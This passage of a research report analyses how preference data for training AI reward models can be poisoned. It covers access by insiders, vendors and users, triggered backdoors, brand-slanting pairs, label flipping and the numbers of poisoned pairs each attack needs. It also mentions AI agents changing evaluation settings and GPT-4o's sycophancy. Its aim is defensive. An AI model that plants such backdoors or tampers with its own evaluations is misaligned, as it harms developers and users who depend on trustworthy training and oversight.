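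The use of customers' own platforms, which Mercor points to, does limit this route. If annotators enter their labels directly into OpenAI's or Google's system, an intruder in the vendor's database can't change them there. But the vendor still decides who gets an account on the customer's platform, and may handle instructions and questions on its own systems. According to TechInformed, Mercor's projects can use Slack for messages, Airtable and Notion for shared tables and documents, and Okta to manage access to such tools. The list of what to check should include these tools and whoever administers Okta.

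Outsiders can also gain write access without hacking when documents are shared carelessly. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes project files that Scale AI kept in public Google Docs, some of which anyone with the link could edit. The files included at least seven instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot. A stranger who found an editable manual could have changed it to tell honest labelers to prefer the wrong answers. This is only a possibility, and workers might well have questioned a strange new rule.

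After the March attack, hackers released another malicious version of LiteLLM in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May. LiteLLM removed the file at the time but never revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The package stayed online for about two hours and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Less than five hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Here too the attacker was after access and computing power. But any company that prepares preference data with such tools is exposed to such attacks, even a developer that does all its labeling in-house.

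### The developer's own staff

Employees don't need a stolen password to tamper with training. In the best-known accusation of this kind, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said an intern it dismissed in August 2024 had "maliciously interfered" with model training. The company then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and asked for a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) called legal action against an intern over such a sum unusual.

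ByteDance said the intern tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

Rumours on Chinese social media put the damage far higher, at tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 graphics processors. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated". It also said that the intern belonged to a commercial technology team, had no experience at its AI Lab and did not affect its large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). A company has reasons to play down such damage, though a court claim for wasted resources discourages it from going too far.

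If the accusation is true, a junior employee was able to disrupt training for weeks before losing his job. The case is weaker evidence about preference data, because the alleged target was code and the alleged result was wasted computing, which colleagues eventually notice. An employee who wanted a backdoor would try to keep the training run working normally. But someone who can change training code may not need false labels, because a few altered lines could reverse labels as the program reads them and leave the stored dataset unchanged. An audit of who can edit the data should therefore also cover who can edit the code that loads it.

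### AI systems as labelers

Developers sometimes label data with another company's language model. According to Rogelberg, a ByteDance spokesperson said the company had used ChatGPT for annotation early in the development of its own model and later removed it. Sometimes nobody has approved the model, as when a contractor pastes a task into a chatbot and submits the reply. The dataset then records the chatbot's judgement as a human's, and the developer's list of who can write to the dataset omits the chatbot.

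An AI labeler has no personal or financial motive to poison the data, but a single change to it can affect a large number of labels. Many people labeling separately make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, while one model tends to repeat the same mistake on every pair where it applies. If the labeling model slightly favours answers that mention a certain company, the bias can affect the entire dataset without anyone having flipped a label.

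An employee can cause such a change by editing the labeler's instructions, which may be a page of text, and the company that supplies the model can cause one by updating it. An attacker who poisoned the model's own training could have planted a backdoor that affects its judgements. Anyone who writes the prompts or answers that the model reads can try to hide instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection. A software library such as LiteLLM passes requests to a model and returns its replies, so a malicious version could in principle rewrite labels, though the reported malicious versions stole credentials instead.

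OpenAI says some of its AI agents ran commands on its research computers in July 2026 and changed evaluation settings. The list of who can write to the preference data should therefore also include AI agents with no labeling task.

### From weak gatekeeping to poisoning

These events show that unauthorized people work under other people's names on labeling platforms, that contractors submit work their employers forbid, and that outsiders can break into a major vendor. If the account of the contractor who picked bad answers on purpose is true, at least one labeler has already carried out crude sabotage. The case against the ByteDance intern, if proven, would show that staff have done so too, though he denies it and the alleged tampering involved code.

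The more frightening attacks are still only plausible. No case here involves one person using many accounts to plant a chosen behaviour, an intruder or manager changing labels at a vendor, an employee inserting a backdoor through preference pairs, or anyone steering an AI labeler toward a chosen answer.

If 800 spammers could get onto a labeling platform, one attacker could too, so a developer who relies on such a platform can't claim that outsiders have no way in. But bad labels alone are poor evidence of poisoning, because a spammer wants to be paid and doesn't care what the model learns.

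Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 40 of them on an obscure topic, and spammers give random labels to a randomly assigned 5% of the pairs. They will label about two of the 40 and get about one wrong. An attacker who also controls 5% of the dataset, but can write prompts as well as labels, could devote all 5,000 pairs to that topic and far outnumber the honest ones. An attacker who could only label randomly assigned pairs would get about two of the 40, and flipping both would still leave a large majority of honest labels. The number of records someone controls is therefore a poor measure of their power over the reward model unless one also knows who chose the prompts.

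Careless labeling can be systematic. A tired worker may always pick the longer answer, and hundreds of workers who secretly use the same chatbot will reproduce its biases. Such labels can bias a reward model without any attacker being involved. A deliberate attack would leave more specific evidence, such as wrong labels that cluster around one brand or one odd word and come from accounts with a common owner. The checks in these reports are mostly for gibberish, AI-written text and disguised locations, none of which a patient attacker with a genuine account would need.

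## Access through public datasets and user ratings

Anyone can publish a dataset or rate a chatbot's answers without working for the developer or breaking into its systems. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, warns that outsiders could use public data and user ratings to poison the later stages of training. The poisoned data affects a model only if a developer chooses to train on it.

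### How a public dataset spreads

Researchers share preference datasets mainly through Hugging Face, a website where anyone with a free account can upload data. Other people clean, reformat and merge these datasets, then publish the result under a new name. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on popular public datasets, including versions of UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Prometheus 2 that a group called RLHFlow had republished in a standard format. Whoever republishes a dataset can change it, so a developer who trusts UltraFeedback's creators may need to trust RLHFlow as well.

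*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such merger. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, pooled seven public datasets containing about 378,000 preference pairs and kept about 82,000. Of the retained pairs, only 17% had been labeled by people, 10% by GPT-4, and 73% by ArmoRM, another group's reward model.

The pairs that ArmoRM labeled come from four datasets called Magpie, in which versions of Meta's Llama model wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Liu and colleagues used the same scores to decide which pairs to keep. Since ArmoRM is itself a reward model, poison in its own training data could have affected almost three-quarters of the new dataset's labels. The publisher also supplied the scores with the pairs, so a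 dishonest publisher could have invented high scores to get bad pairs selected.

Liu and colleagues used this dataset to train a reward model that took first place on RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. Other researchers soon adopted the dataset widely. Meta also used public preferences, training the reward models for Llama 2, released in 2023, on about 1.5 million public pairs and 1.4 million of its own. *Best-of-Venom*, a 2024 attack on RLHF, assumes a victim who trains on public pairs that someone has tampered with. Llama 2 shows that at least some large developers have trained on public pairs, but it is harder to tell how many still do, because companies keep their data private.

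### Two flaws that got through

Nobody has documented a deliberately poisoned public preference dataset in real use, but documented accidents give some idea of how much checking a popular dataset gets.

After Skywork released its dataset, RewardBench's maintainers told the company that about 5,000 prompts might overlap with the benchmark's test prompts. A script that searches for shared sequences of seven or more words flagged 5,402 prompts. The maintainers suspected that the Llama model behind the Magpie Ultra subset had trained on the test prompts and reproduced them. Liu and colleagues ran the same script on two other popular datasets, and it flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar. Many of the open reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard had trained on datasets like these.

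Skywork learned from outsiders, after release, that its preference data overlapped with a benchmark, even though a simple text-matching script can find such overlap. The overlap wasn't poisoning, and it didn't inflate test scores, which is the usual harm. Skywork's two reward models scored about half a point higher after the company removed the overlapping pairs and retrained them. Poisoned pairs would be harder to find than overlapping ones because they needn't match any known text.

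*RM-R1* (2025), which trains reward models to reason before they judge, describes a second flaw that looks more like an attack. In every Magpie Ultra pair, only the rejected answer contained a stray marker of the kind that opens a turn in a chat transcript. These pairs made up about 30% of the dataset and mostly covered mathematics and code. A reward model could learn to penalize any answer with the marker while learning very little about mathematics. *RM-R1* lists the cleaned version of the dataset as its source, so Skywork seems to have left this flaw in place when it removed the benchmark prompts.

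An attacker would also want a piece of text that decides the label regardless of the answer's quality, but would make it far less conspicuous. Someone reading a few dozen of these pairs with the right suspicion would have spotted the marker, but could easily miss a pattern confined to 1% of the pairs and one obscure topic.

Skywork's filters would still have stopped some attacks. Liu and colleagues discarded more than three-quarters of the pairs they collected. From one safety dataset, they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly, which would remove many flipped labels. An attacker who uploads poisoned pairs can't know which filters a future user will apply. Without records of where each pair came from, though, that user would have difficulty identifying suspicious pairs.

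### Giving developers a reason to adopt the data

Developers may not use a dataset uploaded by a stranger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, published in October 2026, describes how an attacker could give them a reason to, by offering data that raises a model's benchmark score and also plants a backdoor. The attacker can poison the benchmark itself, in case developers train on its questions, or publish a separate training set that improves results on someone else's unpoisoned benchmark.

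Most of the experiments poison SFT data. At poisoning rates between 2% and 10%, the benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of three tasks, two small models and five versions of the attack, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

Poisoning preference data gave much weaker results. The researchers poisoned 10% of a training set taken from Anthropic's public preference pairs. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and in each poisoned pair the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI that the user hadn't asked for. They trained two models with DPO and measured how often each volunteered such views on new prompts about AI.

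| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Helpfulness score before | Helpfulness score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 30% | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 7% | 58.2 | 76.5 |

Both models had learned the false preference almost perfectly. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which they gave the attacker's answer the higher probability from 6.5% to 98.7% in one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% in the other. But they seldom wrote such answers themselves, and the researchers suggest that DPO's focus on the gap between two answers may be responsible. A reward model might learn the false preference just as well, but the result would then depend on how reinforcement learning used its scores, which this study doesn't test. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the gap between 30% and 7% may be partly due to chance.

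The helpfulness gains are weaker evidence than they seem that developers would be tempted to use the poisoned dataset. They compare each model with itself before any DPO training, and clean pairs might have helped as much or more. In the SFT experiments where the attacker poisoned only the training data, the benchmark gain shrank as the poisoning rate rose. The clean data probably produces most of the gain, so the attacker has to build a dataset good enough to compete with honest ones and then poison a small part of it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether any developer would adopt the data, a decision that may also depend on cost, company policy and the publisher's reputation.

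When developers reuse a dataset, they often ask a language model to rewrite its examples. The researchers tested which triggers survived rewriting by three different models. Rare nonsense tokens disappeared completely, and invisible characters almost completely. When the trigger was the topic of AI, at least 99.58% of the examples kept it. Someone poisoning public data therefore has good reason to use a topic as the trigger instead of a secret word.

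### Poisoning through a thumbs-up

Developers had some reason to think user ratings were safe, because honest users far outnumber any attacker and people can upvote only answers that the model gives.

*LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025) tests a way around the second obstacle. The attacker's prompt asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the attacker upvotes the response when the model gives the false one. The choice has to be roughly even because the attacker can't upvote a statement the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives would reinforce little. The attacker hopes that training on these ratings will make the model more likely to give the false statement in ordinary conversations too.

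The first tests planted facts about invented things, including an animal called a "wag". The researchers trained the model Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the attacker. They then gave it questions with a true and a false option and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the false one. Later tests planted fake financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in American share prices, and insecure code.

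| What the attacker planted | Attacker's share of training examples | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, by random choice | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
| The same, with an ordinary user's question added to the prompt | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| Invented facts, with full write access to the answers | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 97% |
| Fake news, with 2,000 ordinary ratings | 1,000 of 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
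| Fake news, with 10,000 ordinary ratings | 1,000 of 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 of 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

Losing control of the answers weakened the attack considerably, but much of its effect remained. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably have missed the attack.

Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the fake-news attack. Increasing them from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the attacker's share from 33% to 9%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 73%. The researchers trained 240 models for each combination of poisoned and ordinary ratings, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. However, the ordinary ratings were about unrelated subjects, and the model had already trained on the dataset they came from, so it had little to learn from them. Also, nobody in the experiment gave the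 fake news a thumbs-down, as real users might if the model repeated it to them.

The scoring also makes the attack look more effective than it is. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the false one half the time, so 51% means that the model chose the planted facts about as often as the true ones. That is a large change from 5%, but it doesn't show that the model would bring up the false claim unprompted. The researchers conclude that a few hundred poisoned ratings can make a model write insecure code, although their code experiment used 2,000.

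The study's biggest limitation as evidence about reward models is that it didn't use one. The researchers updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains the policy directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the study can't show how far such ratings would corrupt a reward model. They also tested only one model, which has 7 billion parameters and is much smaller than a commercial chatbot, and they note that companies may already filter out this kind of feedback.

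Simple filters like those OpenAI used for InstructGPT might help. The cap of 200 prompts per customer would have let one account supply every poisoned example in the first test, but the near-duplicate filter would have removed most of those examples if the attacker had kept repeating the same instruction.

### What developers do with ratings

OpenAI trains on user ratings. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The practice extended beyond this update, since an earlier post, *Sycophancy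 in GPT-4o* (2025), describes user ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to shape its models' behavior.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its usual tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company overruled them. A user trial measures success partly by thumbs-up ratings, so it is poorly suited to catching a fault that those ratings caused. An attacker who could skew the ratings in both training and the trial would benefit from the same weakness.

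In this case, the upvotes for agreeable answers came from large numbers of ordinary ChatGPT users, not an attack. A single attacker would have far less influence than all those users combined. OpenAI noticed the problem within days of release because the change affected everyone, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. A false claim about one small company would have drawn much less attention.

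Meta has described its use of ratings more fully in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on 1 million examples to predict which answers would get one. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers oversampled these messages until they made up 10% of the training data, roughly a hundred times their natural share.

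In this study, unlike in *LLM Hypnosis*, the researchers trained a reward model on the public's ratings and then used it to train a chatbot. In a trial with real users, the new reward model increased Love reactions by 9.7% at a moderate weight and by 28% at a larger one. When the researchers optimized too strongly for Love reactions, the chatbot learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

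Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", but they did no major filtering and kept the adversarial examples. They had tried removing examples that rewarded unsafe answers, with little benefit. They relied instead on a separate safety reward model, trained on experts' labels. But each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the safety model did not score the answers that the Love model rewarded. A safety model also would not necessarily penalize a false claim about a product or a politely worded advertisement.

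The scale of the data gives better protection. Meta's training set contained about 100,000 hearts. An attacker who got 1,000 hearts into it would control 1% of the hearts and 0.1% of all examples, compared with 9% in the *LLM Hypnosis* test that had the largest number of ordinary ratings. That would hardly affect the reward model's scores overall, but it could matter on a subject where nobody else had left a heart.

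Users who aren't trying to poison a model can also give feedback that reinforces harmful behavior. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of how people respond to chatbots in real conversation logs, reproduces a case in which a user praised the model after getting it to break its safety rules. The user may only have been pleased that the trick worked, but training on the praise would still reinforce harmful answers. A developer would also find it hard to tell this user from someone trying to poison the model.

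A newer case at OpenAI suggests how long a small fault in the rewards can last, though it did not involve user ratings. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to one of the many small incentives that shape a model in training. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company found its first real clue only after releasing GPT-5.4. Because a single mention of a goblin looked harmless, the habit could spread through several versions before anyone traced it. A slight preference for one brand could look just as harmless in any single answer.

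### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing AI models, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each vote amounts to a preference pair in which the visitor controls both the prompt and the label, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as a developer would when training a reward model, but it scores each AI model rather than each answer.

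Three research teams have shown in simulations that attackers could rig the resulting ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), a simulated attacker who controlled 10% of the votes moved each of three test models by more than four places. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) finds that far fewer votes can be enough, with between 163 and about 3,100 needed to move one of the top five models by a single place. The attacker must first identify which model wrote which answer, which a simple classifier based on word counts did with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The hard part is waiting for the right model to appear, and lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 3,100 votes but more than 200,000 prompts.

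Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can avoid most of the wait for the target model to appear in a matchup. Because the site calculates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. In a simulation built on 1.7 million real votes, they could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes by voting strategically in every matchup.

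Poisoning a reward model through these votes would be easier than changing a ranking in one respect, since the attacker would only need to recognize the kind of answer they prefer, not which model wrote it. But a thousand votes are only 0.06% of 1.7 million. That many can change a ranking because neighboring models have nearly equal scores, whereas they would probably affect a reward model only on a subject that few other voters had raised.

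None of the three studies traces a rigged vote into anyone's training data. When the second team published its results in January 2025, the site's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and they were adding logins. A developer who is still worried can check downloaded datasets for leaderboard votes and leave all such votes out of the training data.

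## Estimating how much poisoned data corrupts a reward model

An attacker with write access still has to alter enough preference pairs to change the reward model's scores. In published experiments, the number needed ranged from about 90 to more than 16,000, mostly because the attackers had different goals and controlled different parts of the pair. A poisoning rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another pipeline. Rando and Tramèr needed considerably more poisoned pairs to also change the language model trained with the reward model.

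### A secret word in 212 pairs

Rando and Tramèr used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data, about 42,500 pairs. To simulate their malicious annotator, who controls both prompts and labels, they added the secret word to the prompts in a random subset of pairs and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They assumed nobody checks the labels.

They trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They tested each model on about 2,200 held-out pairs, once as written and once with the trigger added to every prompt. The figures below give the share of pairs in which the model scored the safer answer higher.

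| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,275 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,125 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

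A score below 50% means that the reward model favours the harmful answer more often than the safe one. The clean 7B model's choices differ from the human labels on about 27% of pairs, so reversing all its choices would give a score of about 27%, which is the realistic floor. With 5% of the data poisoned, the model scored 28%, close to complete reversal, and as few as 212 poisoned pairs moved it about two-thirds of the way there. Doubling the poisoned share from 5% to 10% barely lowered the score further.

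Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not drop in the 7B model at any poisoning rate, and it stayed within about 1.5 points of the clean score in the 13B model. The trigger changed the size of the scores as well as their order. As the poisoning rate rose, the trigger made the reward model score the harmful answer higher even on pairs that it ranked most confidently without the trigger. The change in size helps the attacker during policy training, because the policy learns from the gap between scores as well as their order.

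A small number of pairs can do this because the secret word appears in no honest pair, so the attacker controls every label on prompts that contain it.

Selecting which pairs to poison had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, targeting only the most harmful conversations reduced the reward model's accuracy less than random selection did (to 49.1%, against 42.5%), but at 3% it reduced accuracy more (to 29.0%, against 38.2%). Poisoning only conversations about murder also gave mixed results. Rando and Tramèr treat these strategies as roughly equal, and since they report one accuracy for each setting, gaps of several points may be noise. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, worked about as well as the original.

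Two features of the setup affect the estimate in opposite directions. The reward models started from language models that had already gone through SFT on the poisoned data, which may have helped the attack, although the researchers say it works without this. But the attacker could use only prompts and answers that Anthropic had already collected, whereas a real annotator could write prompts designed to draw out one clearly harmful answer and one safe one.

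### Praise for a brand, with no trigger

An attacker can poison preference data to promote a company without using a secret word. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make reward models favour answers that mention a particular entity in a particular tone. They tested both praise and criticism of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell and refugees.

This attacker writes complete preference pairs and adds them to a public dataset. Google's PaLM 2 language model rewrote good answers so that they mentioned the target in the desired tone. In at least half of the poisoned pairs, the rewritten answer is labeled as better than an ordinary poor one. The remaining pairs train the reward model to give lower scores to answers that mention the target in the wrong tone.

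The researchers added 3,500 such pairs (about 1%) to 349,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (about 4.6%) to the 44,000 in one of Anthropic's helpfulness datasets. The reward models were versions of FLAN-T5 XL, an older Google model, and their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%.

After poisoning, the reward models scored the slanted answer above the answer people originally preferred in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and the tone. These rates overstate the effect of poisoning on the Reddit data, where a clean reward model already scored the slanted answer higher 65% of the time, probably because PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than the average Reddit user.

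A better test compares two answers that both mention the target, one in the desired tone and one in the opposite tone. PaLM 2 wrote both, so differences in writing quality should matter less. Clean reward models chose the desired tone about half the time on both datasets, and poisoned ones chose it 92% of the time. Honest pairs probably rarely mention Shell or Pfizer, so again few of them counteract the poisoned pairs, although here the rare feature is in the answers instead of the prompt.

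### Flipping labels and changing nothing else

A contractor who rates other people's conversations can change only the labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that only flip labels. Their attacker wants a chatbot to give longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length.

The RankPoison method first finds the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It then uses a clean reward model to discard pairs whose two answers differ a lot in safety, so that the flips will do little visible damage. Finally, it flips the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset. The dataset is public and contains about 330,000 safety comparisons, so 5% is roughly 16,500 labels.

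All those flips had less effect than 212 pairs containing a secret word. The share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the longer answer higher rose from 42% to 50%, compared with 46% when a random selection of the eligible pairs was flipped. The flips probably had less effect because almost every pair has a longer and a shorter answer, so honest labels counteract the attack throughout the dataset.

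Wang and colleagues also tested a triggered version of the attack, which flipped labels only on prompts containing the word "How". The share rose from 33% to 65% on those prompts and barely changed on all others. Fewer than a quarter of prompts contain the word, so flipping 5% of all labels means flipping more than a fifth of the labels on those prompts. The attack was also easier to detect, because accuracy on safety fell from 71% to 60% on the affected prompts.

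RankPoison requires access to the entire dataset, which Wang and colleagues describe as a worst-case assumption. But in the "How" experiment, random flips among eligible pairs reached 59%, close to RankPoison's 65%. An annotator who received enough suitable pairs could make these flips without seeing anyone else's work.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest attack. Flipping 0.3% of the labels in a 30,000-pair safety dataset, about 90 labels, succeeded 100% of the time. But the goal was much narrower than a backdoor, because the attacker wanted to raise the score of only one answer, the one a clean reward model scored lowest, above the scores of the other answers in the comparison. The attack finds pairs in which the losing answer closely resembles this target and marks the loser as preferred.

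Wu and colleagues explain that this dataset is unusually easy to attack. It contains few distinct prompts and many repeated answers, so a few flipped labels can affect many near-copies of the target. The researchers also ran the language-model experiment only once. On data derived from Amazon product ratings, flipping 1% of labels gave a success rate of 60–70%, and flipping 5% raised it to 100%. In three simulated robot tasks, even flipping 10% gave a success rate of only about 90% in one task and just over 50% in the other two.

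The attacker has to know the pairs available for flipping, but may not need to know much about the model. In the robot tasks, attacks planned on a stand-in model worked about as well as those planned with knowledge of the real model's design. Comparing answers by reward score or by a model's internal representation still requires a trained reward model, which an ordinary annotator would have to build.

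### Finding the cheapest set of flips

RankPoison picks which labels to flip by a rule of thumb, so another attack might get the same result with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for the fewest flips as a standard optimisation problem.

The estimate starts with a simplified reward model. A frozen language model converts each answer into a list of numbers called features, and training adjusts only the weight given to each feature. For Llama 2 7B, the list has 4,096 features. For each pair i, let dᵢ be the features of the honestly preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. If w is the list of weights, the gap between the two answers' scores is w · dᵢ.

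Flipping a label increases the pair's loss by exactly the score gap. In the earlier example with a gap of 1.0, the loss rose from 0.31 to 1.31. Flipping a set of labels therefore adds w · Σdᵢ to the total loss, where the sum covers the flipped pairs. If two sets of flips have the same Σdᵢ, they add the same amount to the loss for every choice of weights, so training produces the same reward model.

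Suppose length is the only feature. The preferred answer is one unit longer than the rejected one in pairs A and B, and two units longer in pair C. The length differences in the flipped pairs add up to 2 whether the attacker flips both A and B or only C. Flipping only C therefore produces the same reward model with one fewer flip.

With thousands of features, the attacker has to match thousands of sums at once. Kusaka and colleagues take the flips from an existing attack and let fᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much of pair i to flip. They then solve this problem:

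minimise Σ fᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢ dᵢ = the sum of dᵢ over the original attack's flips

This is a linear programme, and ordinary software can solve it. The solution may include fractions of a flip, such as 0.4, so the attacker has to round each fᵢ and the match is no longer exact. The number of flips saved depends on redundancy in the data, because when a dataset has far more pairs than features, many combinations of flips give the same sum. In simulations, the attacker saved flips once pairs outnumbered features by about five to one.

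On real data, the method reduced the number of flipped labels only modestly. Starting from RankPoison's 5%, it removed 20–30% of the flips on 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs, 8–13% on a safety dataset of 73,907 pairs, and none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. The largest reduction brings 5% down to about 3.5%, which is still some 5,600 labels. It also halved the attack's effect, with the average increase in answer length falling from 55% to 27%. These tests trained language models directly with DPO, so they didn't measure the effect on a separate reward model.

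To do this, the attacker needs every pair and label in the dataset, the features that the victim's model will use, and a clear description of the reward model they want to produce. An employee with access to the stored data might have all of this information. Someone republishing a public dataset would have the pairs but would need to guess the victim's model. A contractor with an assigned batch has almost none of it, so these reductions shouldn't lower estimates of what a contractor must do.

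*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* addresses a similar problem for a simplified form of DPO, but the attacker can only flip each label or leave it alone. Each flip pushes training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose pushes add up to the desired change. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The researchers tested their two search methods on subsets of 50 and 401 pairs from real data. They built each target from 7 or 10 known flips to ensure that a solution existed.

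A lower limit on the number of flips is more useful to a developer. Because each push has a maximum size, an exact attack needs at least G/(2β) flips, whichever ones the attacker chooses, where G is the size of the total push and β is DPO's penalty setting. The limit applies to the simplified model and to a specified target, so it doesn't show that a commercial pipeline is safe against every attack.

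The table below compares the main experiments. The percentages in the last column measure different things, so a larger change doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Share of data | Records altered or added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | Prompts and labels | 0.5% | 212 | Accuracy with trigger falls from 73% to 42.5% |
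| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | Prompts and labels | 5% | about 2,125 | Accuracy with trigger falls from 73% to 28% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | Whole pairs | 1% | 3,500 | Desired tone wins 92% of the time, up from 49% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | Whole pairs | 4.6% | 2,000 | Desired tone wins 92% of the time, up from 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, no trigger | Labels, chosen from the whole dataset | 5% | about 16,500 | Longer answer wins 50% of the time, up from 42% |
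| Wu and colleagues, safety data | Labels, chosen from the whole dataset | 0.3% | about 90 | One chosen answer outscores the others |
| Kusaka and colleagues, Anthropic data | Labels, with knowledge of the dataset and features | 3.5–4% | about 5,600–6,400 | Longer answers after DPO, with no reward model tested |

### Does the count or the share matter?

If 212 poisoned pairs can corrupt a reward model trained on 42,500 pairs, corrupting one trained on a million might take the same number of poisoned pairs, or it might take the same share, which would be about 5,000. Rando and Tramèr's results don't show which, because their experiments kept the dataset size fixed, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the data always rose together.

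The best evidence that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a pretraining attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers also used SFT to plant a backdoor much like Rando and Tramèr's, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

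The researchers did not test whether the same holds for reward models. They also did not test whether adding many more proper refusals would weaken the backdoor. The extra clean data in their SFT experiments consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests with proper refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that affect how an AI agent calls software tools, also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on one small model, no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The number needed varies between attacks, so neither 250 nor 750 can safely be assumed for preference pairs.

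The post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack on SFT that depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is the same 40% share. That result could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites more support for the share from a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues. They found that the number of preference pairs an attacker must inject to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

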